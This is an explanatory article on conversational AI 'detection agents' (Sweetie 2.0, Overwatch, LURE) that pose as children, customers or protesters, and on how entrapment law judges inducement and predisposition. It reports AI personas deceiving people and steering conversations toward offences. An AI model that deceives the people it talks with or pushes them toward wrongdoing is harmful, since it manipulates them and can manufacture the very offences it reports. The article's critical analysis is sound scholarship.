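# Entrapment by AI: when conversational agents deployed to detect wrongdoing induce it

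## What detection agents are and where they are used

A *detection agent* is a conversational AI system that an organisation deploys to find or document wrongdoing by talking to people, usually under a false identity. It may pose as a child in a chat room, a customer for an illegal service or a sympathiser in a political group. A charity, several American police departments and a team of university researchers have tried such systems. The person talking to the agent believes it is human, and their replies may become evidence.

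Detection agents automate the *sting*, an older method in which an undercover investigator gives someone the chance to commit an offence and records the result. *Webcam Child Sex Tourism*, a 2013 study by the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes Netherlands, lists four elements of a sting, taken from an American policing research centre. They are an opportunity or enticement to commit a crime, a target whom the investigators think likely to commit it, an undercover or hidden observer, and a climax, which is normally an arrest.

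An investigator who entices someone may cause the offence that the operation then reports. A *manufactured offence* is one that the person would not have committed, in this or a similar form, without the investigator's influence. *Entrapment* is the legal term for a sting that goes too far, and countries differ on the test and the remedy. Whether the person would have committed the offence anyway is a factual question that does not depend on the legal term. The same question arises when a company or charity runs the agent and no court hears the case.

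### Why investigators use stings

Most police work starts with a complaint, but some offences produce none. In a drug sale or a bribe, both sides want the deal. When an employee sells customer data, the customers do not know they have lost anything. In other cases the victim knows but cannot or will not speak.

Terre des Hommes Netherlands studied an offence of this last kind, in which adults pay to direct and watch the sexual abuse of children in another country over a live webcam. The customers are in a different jurisdiction, and children in the Philippines rarely report the abuse because they and their families depend on the money. By 2013 the charity could find only six customers who had been convicted worldwide, although it was estimated that there were tens of thousands of child victims in the Philippines alone. It concluded that the police should go where the offenders gather instead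 of waiting for reports.

Offences can take place without anyone complaining, which is a good argument for stings. But a complainant can also confirm, independently of the investigator, that an offence took place. In a sting, the investigator is often the only witness and is also the other party to the deal.

The argument for automating the work is that software can keep up far more conversations than officers can. *AI in Criminal Law* (Custers, 2022) makes this point about hidden online markets, where criminals admit newcomers only after they have slowly built a reputation. The Dutch charity met the same limit in its chat rooms, where a researcher posing as a child would receive between 10 and 30 private messages on entering a room but could hold at most three conversations at a time.

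### Four levels of activity

How much an agent does matters more here than how it works inside. It is useful to distinguish four levels:

- *Watching.* The agent reads public posts and chats and writes to nobody.
- *Waiting as a decoy.* The agent has a name, a profile or an advertisement that invites contact, but leaves the first message to others.
- *Answering.* The agent replies to people who have written to it and follows where they lead.
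- *Starting and steering.* The agent writes first, or moves the conversation towards a goal of its own.

An agent that only watches cannot induce an offence, because it never addresses anyone. A decoy that waits adds only a chance to offend. Once the agent answers, each of its messages may change what the person does next. Starting a conversation and steering it usually go together, but an agent can let the other side start and still direct everything that follows, as the best-documented system did.

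### Sweetie

In the spring of 2013, four researchers at Terre des Hommes Netherlands posed as Filipino girls aged between 9 and 12 in 19 public chat rooms. They spent about 1,600 hours there in total over ten weeks. Their chat names included an age, a sex and a place, and they never made the first contact. They counted 20,172 approaches and identified 1,000 people from 71 countries, 999 men and one woman, using public databases and details those people volunteered.

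"Sweetie" was a computer animation of a ten-year-old girl, which the researchers controlled and showed over a webcam to people who wanted to see the child before going further. The name now refers to the whole project, although the animation contributed to only 20 of the 1,000 identifications. People, rather than software, wrote all of the messages in the conversations.

The researchers never initiated contact, but they were much less strict about later messages. They counted someone as an offender if that person requested a sexual performance or accepted the offer of one, so the proposal could come from the decoy. In most cases they asked for payment. In 290 of the 1,000 cases they also claimed that an eight-year-old sister was present and asked whether the man wanted her to take part. Terre des Hommes Netherlands explains that the invented sister was a pretext for asking the man to keep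 himself covered while the researcher collected identifying details, but the decoy still suggested the graver offence in those cases. The charity adds that the suggestion seemed to appeal to every man who received it, so the answers did not distinguish one man from another. This does not make the men harmless. They had opened a private conversation with someone who presented herself as a young child, and the researchers repeated her age before going on.

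Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* (2016) lists arrests in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Poland. Only one arrest was based purely on chats with the decoy. In most cases the chats led police to search the suspect's home, and they made the arrest for possessing child abuse images. Images collected before the suspect met the decoy are stronger evidence than the chats on the question of inducement, because the decoy could not have prompted the suspect to collect them. Legal researchers from Leiden and Tilburg compared 18 countries and found that in 13 of them, trying to have webcam sex with a fictitious child could be punishable because the user believed the child was real.

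The charity then commissioned Tracks Inspector, a software company, to automate the work. Buwalda (2017), who worked on the resulting chatbot, Sweetie 2.0, as an intern, describes it in *Open source systems for dialogue systems*. The rule-based chatbot compared each incoming message with stored patterns and replied with a line that a scriptwriter had prepared. It waited in the chat room for someone to approach it, and the system treated everyone who did so as a "person of interest". The script then had three goals: to make clear to the man that he was talking to a child, to find out whether he wanted sexual contact and would pay for it, and to get his contact details. When the chatbot reached one goal, it turned the conversation towards the others.

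Much of the engineering was meant to keep the chatbot from being found out. The designers delayed its replies, because no child types instantly, and wrote its lines in imperfect English. The system merged accounts that shared an email address, which helped show who came back repeatedly. An operator could switch the chatbot off and take over any conversation. The system also sent warning messages meant to frighten men off early.

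Sweetie 2.0 therefore waited for the other person to start the conversation, then steered it. The risk of inducing an offence depends largely on what an agent steers towards. A man commits no further offence by giving his email address, but asking him whether he would pay for a sexual performance comes close to proposing one. Under the conditions that Leiden University reported, the chatbot could not approach chat room users itself or encourage online sex with someone who was not soliciting it. With a rule-based system, a lawyer can check much of this beforehand, because all the chatbot's lines are written before the conversation begins.

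Accounts of the Sweetie project tend to exaggerate how much of it was automated. Stănilă, in *Memories of the Future* (2020), disputes an earlier description of Sweetie 2.0 as fully autonomous and calls it a hybrid, which fits the operator's switch in Buwalda's account. Leiden University says 15 chatbots were in the chat rooms in 2013, and Custers credits Sweetie 2.0 with the roughly 20,000 approaches, but the charity itself says four people received them. The figure shows how many adults will write to an apparent child, but it is not evidence of what an automated decoy can do.

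Terre des Hommes closed the programme in July 2021. The charity explained in *New focus in fight against online sexual exploitation* that it did so mainly because it could not guarantee that its undercover work complied with its own child safeguarding policy. It had also come to see detection as a task for police and prosecutors. Its records could not always support a prosecution, and the programme had drifted away from the organisation's normal checks. Some of these reasons apply more to the hidden-camera investigations that the charity had added in 2016, mainly in the Philippines, than to the chatbot. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had objected from the start. Stănilă quotes its spokesman as saying in 2013 that only law enforcement agencies should conduct criminal investigations that use intrusive surveillance.

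### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells Overwatch to American police departments. The company says the product "deploys lifelike virtual agents, which infiltrate and engage criminal networks across various channels". These agents talk to suspects by text message and on social media. WIRED and 404 Media reported on Overwatch in April 2025, as The Marshall Project (2025) noted in a survey of police uses of AI. *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, the main account, was published by 404 Media and draws on dozens of public records requests. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for the product.

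Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, a secondary account from August 2025, describes how Overwatch scans social media and other open channels for potential suspects, then adopts a persona to talk to them. One sample persona is "Jason", a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent who finds it hard to talk to girls. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks the appropriate dialect of Arabic. Others are escorts, pimps and protesters. The scanning is only watching, but infiltrating a network requires contact, so the vendor's description places Overwatch at the level of starting and steering conversations.

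The range of targets is wider than in any of the other systems. It includes suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. Because protest is not an offence, an agent that befriends protesters has no particular crime to investigate. If evidence of a crime does emerge after some weeks of conversation, it will be hard to tell whether the idea came from the protester or the agent.

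No public results show whether Overwatch works or what its personas say to people. 404 Media knew of no arrests resulting from its use as of the summer of 2024. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, whose office had a contract, said that six months of use had produced none, according to Criminal Legal News, although his office was following a lead in an arson case. The lack of known arrests does not show that Overwatch fails, because police may use such a tool to gather intelligence without ever making an arrest that anyone can trace to it.

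Massive Blue declined to say which departments use the product or how many arrests it has helped to make. Its founder argued that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and trafficking victims' lives. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a member of Pinal County's board of supervisors, asked for an explanation, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets" and that he did not want to tip off "the bad guys". Koebler requested presentations and instructions on the product under Arizona's public records law, but the county rejected the request (*Massive Blue (Pinal County)*). Police ordinarily keep live investigations secret, but here the secrecy also covers the personas' general instructions, which an outsider would need to judge whether the personas find offences or produce them.

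The market still exists. In August 2026, KUAR's public radio item *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) covered a company offering AI personas to police departments across the United States.

### LURE

Research systems are easier to examine. *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LURE, a system that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to chat with sellers on the messaging service Telegram. The sellers offered paid video sex chats, which the researchers chose to study because criminals use them for impersonation and blackmail.

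LURE first searches Telegram with keywords and follows the links channels use to advertise one another. A language model then reads the collected messages, picks out accounts that promote the service, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Finally, the agent messages the seller, posing as a customer, asks about prices and payment, and reads any text hidden in images, such as payment codes.

Across 98 groups, the researchers found 120 suspected sellers and wrote to 53 of them. Fifteen never replied, eight broke off early, and 30 continued and disclosed at least one way to pay. The researchers report this as a success rate of 56.6%; among the 38 sellers who replied, the rate was 79%. They conclude that the model passed for a human customer in most cases, but this was a mild test, because the conversations had a median length of three rounds and a seller quoting prices has little reason to wonder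 who the buyer is.

A member of the team read each of LURE's messages before it went out, to avoid harming real people, and this kept the experiment small. The check mattered because a language model composes its replies as it goes, so nobody can approve them in advance the way the scriptwriters of Sweetie 2.0 could approve its lines.

LURE starts the conversation and steers it, which puts it at the highest level of activity. Yet it seems unlikely to have corrupted anyone, because the sellers had advertised before it wrote to them and it asked for what they were already offering. The decoys of 2013 waited for the first message but then, in 290 cases, proposed something worse than what the man had come for. A higher level gives an agent more room to influence people, but whether it induces wrongdoing depends on what it says and on what the person was already doing. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge,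 paid video sex chat is also a legal grey area in many countries, so a seller who names a price to LURE has not necessarily committed a crime.

### Officers behind generated photographs

News reports often mention detection agents alongside police stings that use AI-generated images but have no software writing the messages. In 2026, American police in Connecticut and Livonia used AI-generated photographs as the face of a decoy and typed the messages themselves. The Sweetie operation worked the same way in 2013, with an animation instead of a still picture. A convincing image does matter. Once the Dutch researchers showed the animated girl, people took about a minute on average to give enough information to be identified. But an officer can hold only a few conversations at once, and can later explain in court why he or she wrote the messages.

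### A running example

None of the real cases isolates the agent's conduct, since the people, the offences and the technology all change together. An invented case can hold the rest still. A clerk at a company is in debt and has access to customer records. Nobody knows whether the clerk has ever thought of selling them. Investigators deploy a detection agent that poses as a buyer, and it behaves in one of four ways:

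- **Version A.** The agent posts an advertisement offering to buy customer records, and waits.
- **Version B.** The agent writes to the clerk and asks once whether the records are for sale, at the going price.
- **Version C.** The agent befriends the clerk and keeps asking for three weeks.
- **Version D.** The agent asks once, as in B, but offers ten times the going price.

Suppose the clerk sells in all four cases. Each time, a stranger has received the customers' data, and the investigators have the same file and the same recorded sale. In A, the clerk had to find and answer the advertisement. In C, three weeks of messages came before the sale, possibly including several refusals, and a summary that begins with the clerk's "yes" would leave them out.

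Versions A, B and C are in ascending order on the four-level scale. The agent waits in A, sends a single opening message in B, and steers at length in C. The agent in D sends the same message as in B with only the number changed, so D does not fit on that scale.

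## Opportunity and inducement

Versions B and D of the clerk's story differ only in the price, yet a court might well accept one and reject the other. An *opportunity* is a chance to offend like those that arise in ordinary life, with no added pressure or reward. *Inducement* is anything beyond opportunity that makes a person more likely to offend, such as repeated requests, pleas, friendship or an unusual reward. Courts generally allow investigators to offer opportunities, but they have argued since the 1930s about what should happen when investigators use inducement.

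### Whisky and heroin

The US Supreme Court first accepted entrapment as a defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). In July 1930, during Prohibition, a federal agent called Martin and three local men visited Sorrells at his home in North Carolina. Martin posed as a visitor from out of town, though he had in fact served in the same army division as Sorrells in the First World War. He asked for liquor, and Sorrells said he had none. He asked again without success, and the conversation turned to the war. Sorrells went out after Martin's third request (another witness counted as many as five) and returned within half an hour with half a gallon of whisky, which Martin bought for $5. The trial judge would not let the jury consider entrapment, and Sorrells faced eighteen months in prison.

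The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted the false identity and the request for whisky, since officers may "merely afford opportunities or facilities" for an offence and may use tricks to catch people already engaged in crime. It objected to Martin's persistence and his use of shared war memories. One of the visitors, a veteran of the division, testified that he believed "one former war buddy would get liquor for another". But three government witnesses said that Sorrells had a reputation as a rum runner, and he found the whisky quickly. The Court held that a jury should have weighed this conflicting evidence.

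In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the informant appealed to pity. *United States v. Mayfield* (2014), in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reviewed the line of entrapment cases, recounts the facts. Sherman was trying to give up heroin when he met Kalchinian, a patient of the same doctor, who had become an informant after federal agents caught him dealing. Kalchinian claimed to be in withdrawal and asked Sherman to find him a supply. Sherman refused several times before giving in. He shared what he bought with Kalchinian, who paid half the price plus Sherman's expenses, including cab fares. The Supreme Court found entrapment as a matter of law, meaning that no reasonable jury could have decided otherwise.

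The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Poehlman* (2000), quoting an earlier case, defines inducement as an opportunity "plus something else", typically excessive pressure or an appeal to a non-criminal motive. Sorrells was obliging an old comrade and Sherman was helping a sick man, and neither stood to make much money. Someone who would never deal for profit may do it as a favour, so agreement obtained this way is poor evidence that the person was already a dealer.

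### The subjective and objective tests

The justices who sided with Sorrells and Sherman disagreed about why they should win. The majority reasoned that Congress cannot have meant its criminal statutes to cover otherwise innocent people whom government officers had lured into breaking them. This led to the *subjective test*, under which the defence depends on whether the defendant was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the offence before the investigator made contact. In an earlier appeal in Sherman's case, Judge Learned Hand divided the matter into two questions: did the agent induce the offence, and if so, was the accused ready and willing anyway? The Ninth Circuit's *5.2 Entrapment*, a set of notes on instructing juries, confirms that in federal courts a "yes" to the second question defeats the defence, however strong the inducement was.

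Justice Roberts in *Sorrells* and Justice Frankfurter in *Sherman* thought that courts should examine the investigators rather than the defendant. They favoured an *objective test*, which asks whether the investigators' conduct was acceptable, whoever the defendant was. On their view, the court refuses to hear the case in order to protect the integrity of its own process, and a judge rather than a jury should decide whether there was entrapment.

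The US Supreme Court split five to four over this disagreement in *United States v. Russell* (1973). Shapiro, an undercover agent, suspected Richard Russell and two other men of making methamphetamine. He offered them a scarce but legal ingredient in return for half of the drug they made with it. One of the men told him that they had been making the drug for seven months, and Shapiro saw an empty bottle of the same ingredient in their laboratory. Russell conceded that he may have been predisposed to commit the crime, and the majority held that this defeated his claim of entrapment. It added that an agent has to offer a drug ring something of value to gain its members' trust.

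Justice Stewart, dissenting, asked why the agent had not waited for the men to find the chemical themselves and then bought the drug. He also objected that the subjective test lets prosecutors prove predisposition with rumours and old suspicions that no court would otherwise admit. Worse, he argued, it allows the police to do to a person with a record what they may not do to anyone else. Frankfurter had similarly argued that if the police approach two suspects at the same time and in the same manner, one should not go to jail merely because he has a previous conviction.

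The majority answered that the objective test would free someone who planned a crime and carried it out, merely because the agents' methods might have induced a hypothetical innocent person to commit it. This is a real drawback of the test, which lets some guilty people go free in exchange for a rule about methods that applies to everyone.

The objective test is easier to apply than the subjective test when a detection agent follows a script. If the agent sends the same messages to a thousand people, a judge can rule on those messages once, whereas the subjective test requires an inquiry into each person who said yes. This advantage shrinks when the agent is built on a language model, because no two people receive quite the same messages.

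### A claim about risk

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes, wrote the objective test into section 2.13 of its Model Penal Code in 1962. Under that section, an official seeking evidence of an offence commits entrapment if he encourages a person to commit it either by lying to make the person believe the conduct is legal, or by using methods of persuasion or inducement that create a substantial risk that people who are not ready to commit the offence will commit it. The defendant has to show that he probably acted in response to the entrapment, and the judge decides without a jury. The defence does not cover injuring or threatening a third person.

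The rule on methods concerns the risk they create, regardless of whether this defendant was ready to offend. A judge has to imagine the same methods used on people who were not ready, and ask how likely it is that some of them would commit the offense. The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk, and judges have relied mostly on experience and intuition, although investigators could test an AI agent's methods on volunteers before using them.

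Federal courts make the same estimate when they decide whether there was inducement. *Poehlman* refers to a "substantial risk" that an otherwise law-abiding citizen would offend, and *Mayfield* to a risk that someone would offend who would not have done so if left alone. The objective and subjective tests differ only after this step. Under the objective test, a finding that the methods were too risky settles the main issue, while under the subjective test the jury must still consider the defendant's predisposition.

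### What counts as "something more"

*Mayfield* contains the fullest modern list of inducements. Leslie Mayfield had convictions for burglary and for violent crimes connected with a carjacking. In 2009 he took a temporary job and became friends with a co-worker, Potts, who was secretly a government informant. The account that follows is Mayfield's own, which the court had to accept at that stage.

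Potts invited Mayfield to sell cocaine, then proposed robbing a house where a gang stored its drugs. Mayfield refused both times. Potts raised the robbery every day at work, talked about the needs of Mayfield's family and showed off a truck he claimed to have bought with the proceeds of another robbery. When Mayfield could not afford to repair his car after an accident, Potts gave him $180. The following week Potts pointed to Mayfield's old gang tattoo and mentioned that he himself was still associated with the gang. Mayfield understood this as a threat about the debt and agreed to the robbery that day. The trial judge barred the entrapment defence, the jury convicted Mayfield, and he was sentenced to 322 months in prison.

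The full bench of the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial. It held that investigators do not induce a crime merely by making contact, suggesting it and offering an ordinary opportunity to commit it. An opportunity is "ordinary" if it is close to how people usually carry out that crime. Inducement requires some further conduct that creates the risk. The court's open-ended list of examples includes repeated persuasion, fraudulent representations, threats, coercion, harassment, a reward larger than the crime normally brings, and pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship. The judges doubted that each of Potts's methods would have been enough alone, but thought a jury could find inducement in all of them together. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gerald Sewell* repeats the list under the name "plus factors".

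"Fraudulent representations" is most sensibly read as lies that bear on the reasons for committing the offence. It cannot mean every lie, because all undercover work would then count as inducement, and the Supreme Court said in *Russell* that deceit alone does not defeat a prosecution. An agent that says "I am a buyer" only conceals who is asking, but one that says "Everyone in your department does this, and nobody gets hurt" gives the clerk a reason to sell.

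The agents had described a house with three armed guards, and Judge Easterbrook argued in dissent that no ordinarily law-abiding person would join such a robbery at any price. His argument applies to stings generally, since an offer that sounds dangerous enough screens out people who are not already inclined to violence. The argument has some merit, but it helps little with offences that look safe and easy. For example, a clerk can copy customer records in a minute and may never see who suffers.

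### The ordinary customer

English judges drew a similar line by comparing the officer with other people. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, started from the principle that the state may not lure its citizens into crime and then prosecute them for it. Entrapment is not a defence in English law, but the judge can *stay* the case, halting the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process.

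As a guide, Lord Nicholls asked whether the police had offered only an "unexceptional opportunity", doing no more than others could be expected to do in the circumstances. Plain-clothes officers may buy a can of lager from a shop not licensed to sell it, or take a taxi outside the area where its driver may work, because any customer might do the same. At the other extreme, he imagined an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs and keeps offering more money until the addict gives in. Looseley had supplied heroin to an undercover officer three times, according to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*. He lost because the officer had acted as any heroin user might and had applied no pressure.

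The comparison is easier to make in a shop than in a criminal market. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that ordinary members of the public do not take part in large-scale drug dealing, so their behaviour supplies no standard for it. Lord Nicholls also said that courts should consider how vulnerable the defendant was, since an offer that does not tempt one person may be a strong inducement to another.

Two later cases show how much friendliness English courts will tolerate from undercover officers. In *R v M* (2011), an officer spent weeks gaining the trust of a man addicted to heroin and alcohol. According to the defence, the officer also bought M sherry because most local shops had banned him. The officer then asked once where he could get drugs, and M telephoned a dealer and handed over two wraps. The trial judge stayed the case because M would not have supplied anything if the officer had not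 asked. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the officer had used no pressure or persuasion and offered no inducement to commit the offence.

The Court of Appeal found no entrapment in *R. v Moore & Anor* (2013), where officers had sold a woman cheap cigarettes and wine before one of them asked whether anyone nearby had cocaine. She at once offered to get it by the ounce, quoted £1,300 and said she might need a day. The officer asked her five times whether she was happy with her part in the deal. On this approach, a friendship is not in itself an inducement, though asking for the crime as a favour to a friend might be.

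An AI agent posing as a customer should offer no more money, and persist no longer, than an ordinary customer would. A real buyer who is refused three times usually tries someone else, because time costs money. An automated agent can keep asking for months at almost no cost, though few real buyers would persist that long.

### Six months of e-mail

*Poehlman* is the closest human precedent for a conversational detection agent, since the federal agents and the defendant interacted almost entirely in writing. Mark Poehlman had served almost 17 years in the Air Force. His wife divorced him, and the Air Force retired him early, after he admitted that he could not stop cross-dressing. Lonely and depressed, he looked for a partner in online discussion groups, where several women rebuked him harshly. In 1995 he answered an advertisement from "Sharon", a persona that federal agents were using to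 find child molesters.

| Date | Writer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Before 27 July 1995 | Sharon | Advertises as a divorced mother of three who wants someone to understand her family's "unique needs". |
| Before 27 July | Poehlman | Wants a long-term relationship leading to marriage and does not mind children. |
| 27 July | Sharon | Wants help with the children's "special education" from someone who ignores society's views. Will understand if he is not interested. |
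| 31 July | Poehlman | Describes his cross-dressing and his hopes for an adult partner. Would treat the children as his own. |
| 1 August | Sharon | Wants a "special man teacher" for the children and nothing for herself. Hints at a sexual meaning. |
| 2 August | Poehlman | Is interested but does not know what she expects beyond "proper morals" and support. Hopes for a relationship with her. |
| 2 August | Sharon | Tells him he does not understand. Rules out a relationship and asks him to describe a first lesson, promising not to be angry. |
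| 3 August | Poehlman | Will teach whatever she wishes. His messages about the children become sexual from about this point. |
| 30 August | Sharon | Uses the female name he has begun to sign with. Asks why he has not mentioned the two younger children. |
| 31 August | Poehlman | Includes them in his plans. |
| 18 September | Sharon | Rejects his proposals of marriage. Will continue her search if he does not accept her terms. |
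| 19 September | Sharon | Asks for more detail, which will help her choose the teacher. |
| 13 December | Sharon | Will look for someone else if he does not want the role. |
| 18 January 1996 | Sharon | Reports on jobs for him near her home. |

Poehlman eventually travelled from Florida to California, where officers arrested him in a hotel. He served a year in state prison. A federal jury later convicted him of crossing state lines to have sex with minors, and he was sentenced to a further 121 months. The Ninth Circuit threw out the federal conviction by two votes to one and ordered his release.

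Judges Kozinski and Thompson disagreed about who had raised the offence first. Thompson, dissenting, pointed out that Sharon never explicitly mentioned sex with the children, as Poehlman had admitted at trial, and that every specific act was his idea. Kozinski, for the majority, replied that her meaning was clear, because when Poehlman offered to be a stepfather, she told him that he did not understand. Both descriptions fit the e-mails. If an investigator hints and then asks for details, the suspect will be the first to name the crime in the transcript, so a search for the first explicit message would have found Poehlman's. Kozinski's reading is better because it takes account of what Poehlman said before the hints took effect. He had an opportunity on 27 July and again on 1 August, and both times he talked about something else.

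They also disagreed about Sharon's repeated remark that she would understand if he was not interested. Thompson saw it as a chance for Poehlman to leave, while Kozinski saw it as part of the pressure, because Poehlman would hear from her again only if he agreed to the role. The same remark can both offer a way out and add pressure, and which matters more depends on what the person stands to lose by leaving. Poehlman would have lost the one woman who had accepted him, whereas Moore, whose officer kept asking whether she was happy with the arrangement, would have lost a supply of cheap cigarettes.

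Sharon used no threats and offered no money. She called him by the name he preferred, showed interest in his answers, asked for more, and kept returning to her subject. She also presented the offence as good for the children, saying she had benefited from something similar herself. Kozinski thought that this eased any fear of doing harm, and that her consent as a parent made discovery seem less likely. He added that there would have been no inducement if Sharon had merely responded with enthusiasm to a hint from Poehlman. The agents went wrong by supplying the idea and then making Sharon's affection depend on it.

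Because the court was applying the subjective test, it had to consider predisposition as well as inducement. The majority found no evidence that Poehlman had been disposed to commit the offence before he met Sharon. Thompson gave weight to a remark at the hotel that suggested a long-standing interest in children, and he would have left the question to the jury, which had already decided it against Poehlman. That is a fair objection to overturning the verdict, but the e-mails were still an inducement.

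In *United States v. Anderson*, a man exchanged hundreds of messages with an FBI agent who posed first as a woman of 18 and then as a girl of 15. The Seventh Circuit (2022) held that the trial court had made an error over his entrapment defence.

### Why inducement is wrong

The case against inducement is that the state creates the harm it punishes, uses the person it tempts, and obtains a conviction that proves little. These are separate claims, and the usual reply does not answer all of them.

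Justice Brandeis made the claim about creating harm in a 1928 dissent, when he wrote that a government that has brought about a crime must not then punish "the criminal, its creature". The criminal law exists to prevent harmful conduct, and punishing someone who would otherwise have done nothing prevents none. According to *Mayfield*, a legitimate sting lowers the crime rate by taking an actual criminal off the streets, whereas in an illegitimate one the police cause crimes in order to prosecute them. Although stings often harm nobody, and Sharon's children did not exist, the agents still brought about an attempt at a serious crime and a long prison sentence, neither of which would have occurred without them.

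The claim that entrapment uses people concerns the investigator's purpose. Justice Roberts described an officer who plans a crime "for the sole purpose of obtaining a victim" through conviction and sentence, which treats the person as a means to an arrest. All punishment that aims at deterrence uses people to some extent, so this claim needs a limit. The natural limit is that a person gives the state much less reason to act against him if it had to talk him into offending than if he chose to offend without its pressure.

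The harder an agent has to push, the weaker a "yes" is as evidence of what the person would have done alone. Accepting this doesn't require a theory of state power. It matters to any investigator who sincerely wants to find offenders, because the people caught through inducement may not be the ones the investigator is looking for.

A strong reply is that adults can refuse. Poehlman, for example, could have stopped writing. In 1864 a New York court compared a claim of entrapment to Eve's excuse that the serpent had beguiled her, which the court said had failed in Paradise and ever since. Lord Fraser cited the same story in an English case of 1980 and accepted the excuse only as a reason for a lighter sentence. If a real criminal befriends the clerk for three weeks and buys the records, the clerk is guilty and nobody calls it entrapment. It seems odd that the clerk should go free because the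 buyer turned out to be a police officer.

Because the induced person could have refused, an argument against entrapment cannot depend on their innocence. Justice Stewart accepted this in *Russell*, reasoning that the temptation is the same whoever offers it and the person who yields is no less guilty. He concluded that the test must be the conduct of the government agents. Even if a person deserves blame, the state may lack the standing to impose it because it arranged the offence. The power to refuse does not answer the charge of using people either, since a fraudster's victims could also have refused.

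The reply is partly right about the evidence. If nearly everyone would have refused, accepting is evidence about the person who accepts. Heavy inducement makes fewer people refuse, so accepting becomes weaker evidence. Its strength therefore depends on how others respond to the same treatment, which the Model Penal Code also considers.

The legal doctrine of entrapment restrains government agents, so a clerk may be unable to plead entrapment when a private employer's chatbot induces a breach. The employer can still dismiss the clerk for that breach, and the objections about using people and about weak evidence apply to the employer just as they do to the police.

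### The clerk again

| Version | Added to the opportunity | Subjective test | Objective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advertisement | Nothing | No entrapment | No entrapment |
| B. One request at the going price | Nothing, if real buyers behave this way | No entrapment in most federal courts | No entrapment |
| C. Three weeks of friendship and requests | Persistence and an appeal to friendship | Entrapment, unless the clerk was already ready to sell | Probably entrapment |
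| D. One request at ten times the price | An unusual reward | Entrapment, unless the clerk was already ready to sell | Probably entrapment |

Version A is safe only while the agent just waits. Poehlman also began by answering an advertisement, and the inducement came in the replies he received.

The federal appeals court in New York would treat B differently from most other federal appeals courts, because it counts any government initiation of a crime as inducement. It would then consider whether the clerk was predisposed. In England, B passes if buyers of stolen data write to employees out of the blue at that price. If nobody does, the opportunity is no longer unexceptional. Because the clerk is in debt, adding just "I know you need this money", as Potts told Mayfield, would turn B from an ordinary offer into a plea based on need.

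In C, much depends on what happened during the three weeks. If the agent chatted about football and asked once, the case resembles *R v M*, where the court found nothing improper. If the clerk refused four times and the agent kept asking as a friend, it resembles *Sorrells* and *Sherman*.

D offers ten times the going price but involves no persistence or friendship, so a reviewer who looked only for pressure in the transcript would miss the problem. Mayfield's list of inducements includes rewards beyond what the crime normally brings. Under the Model Penal Code, the judge would ask whether that price is likely to tempt clerks who would turn down an ordinary buyer, and it very probably would tempt those in debt.

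Suppose, finally, that the clerk had sold records to someone else a month before the agent wrote. That sale would not affect whether the methods in C and D were acceptable under the objective test, but it could be enough to convict the clerk in both cases under the subjective test.

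## Predisposition: was the person ready to offend before contact?

A clerk who sold records to someone else a month before the agent wrote was clearly ready to sell. Most people who say yes to an undercover agent have left no such trace. A court then has to work out what they were like before contact, often from what they said after it. Predisposition means readiness before contact, but "readiness" can mean four different things:

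| Meaning | The clerk | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Likes the idea of selling the records | A diary, a remark to a friend |
| Willingness if asked | Would say yes to a buyer | An earlier sale, or a quick yes to an ordinary offer |
| Plan | Has decided what to sell and how | A copied file, a search for buyers |
| Practical means | Can reach the records and a buyer | A password, criminal contacts |

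A person can want to commit a crime without having the practical means to do it. In 1933 Judge Learned Hand listed three ways to prove predisposition: similar crimes in the past, an "already formed design" to commit the crime, and willingness shown by ready agreement. The Second Circuit still applied this list in *United States v. Cromitie* (2013). It includes neither desire alone nor practical means, and the leading American cases since 1933 have mostly been about whether desire can be enough and whether means should be required.

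### Twenty-six months of letters

In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines from a California bookshop. They contained photographs of nude boys, some not yet teenagers, and the purchase was legal. Jacobson testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or over. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post. In the month the law changed, postal inspectors found his name on the shop's mailing list.

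The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) recounts what followed. Two government agencies wrote to him in the name of five invented organisations and one invented pen pal:

- **January 1985.** The "American Hedonist Society" sent a membership form and a questionnaire. Jacobson joined. He gave pre-teen sexual material the second-highest of four ratings, but added that he opposed paedophilia.
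- **May 1986.** "Midlands Data Research" wrote after a long gap, and he replied that he was interested in "teenage sexuality".
- **After that.** The "Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow" claimed to lobby for sexual freedom. Jacobson rated his interest in pre-teen material as above average but not high, and complained about attacks on the freedom of the press. The institute sent him a list of pen pals, but he wrote to none of them.
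- **The pen pal.** A postal inspector wrote to him anyway as "Carl Long", using a technique called mirroring, in which the writer reflects whatever interests the other person expresses. Jacobson told Long that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties. He wrote two letters and then stopped.
- **Spring 1987.** The Customs Service, posing as a Canadian company, sent a brochure for illegal photographs. Jacobson placed an order, which nobody filled. The Postal Service, posing as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", then mocked the "hysterical nonsense" about pornography and offered a catalogue. He ordered a magazine, and officers arrested him after it arrived.

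By March 1987 the mailings had gone on for 26 months. When officers searched his house, they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's letters, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

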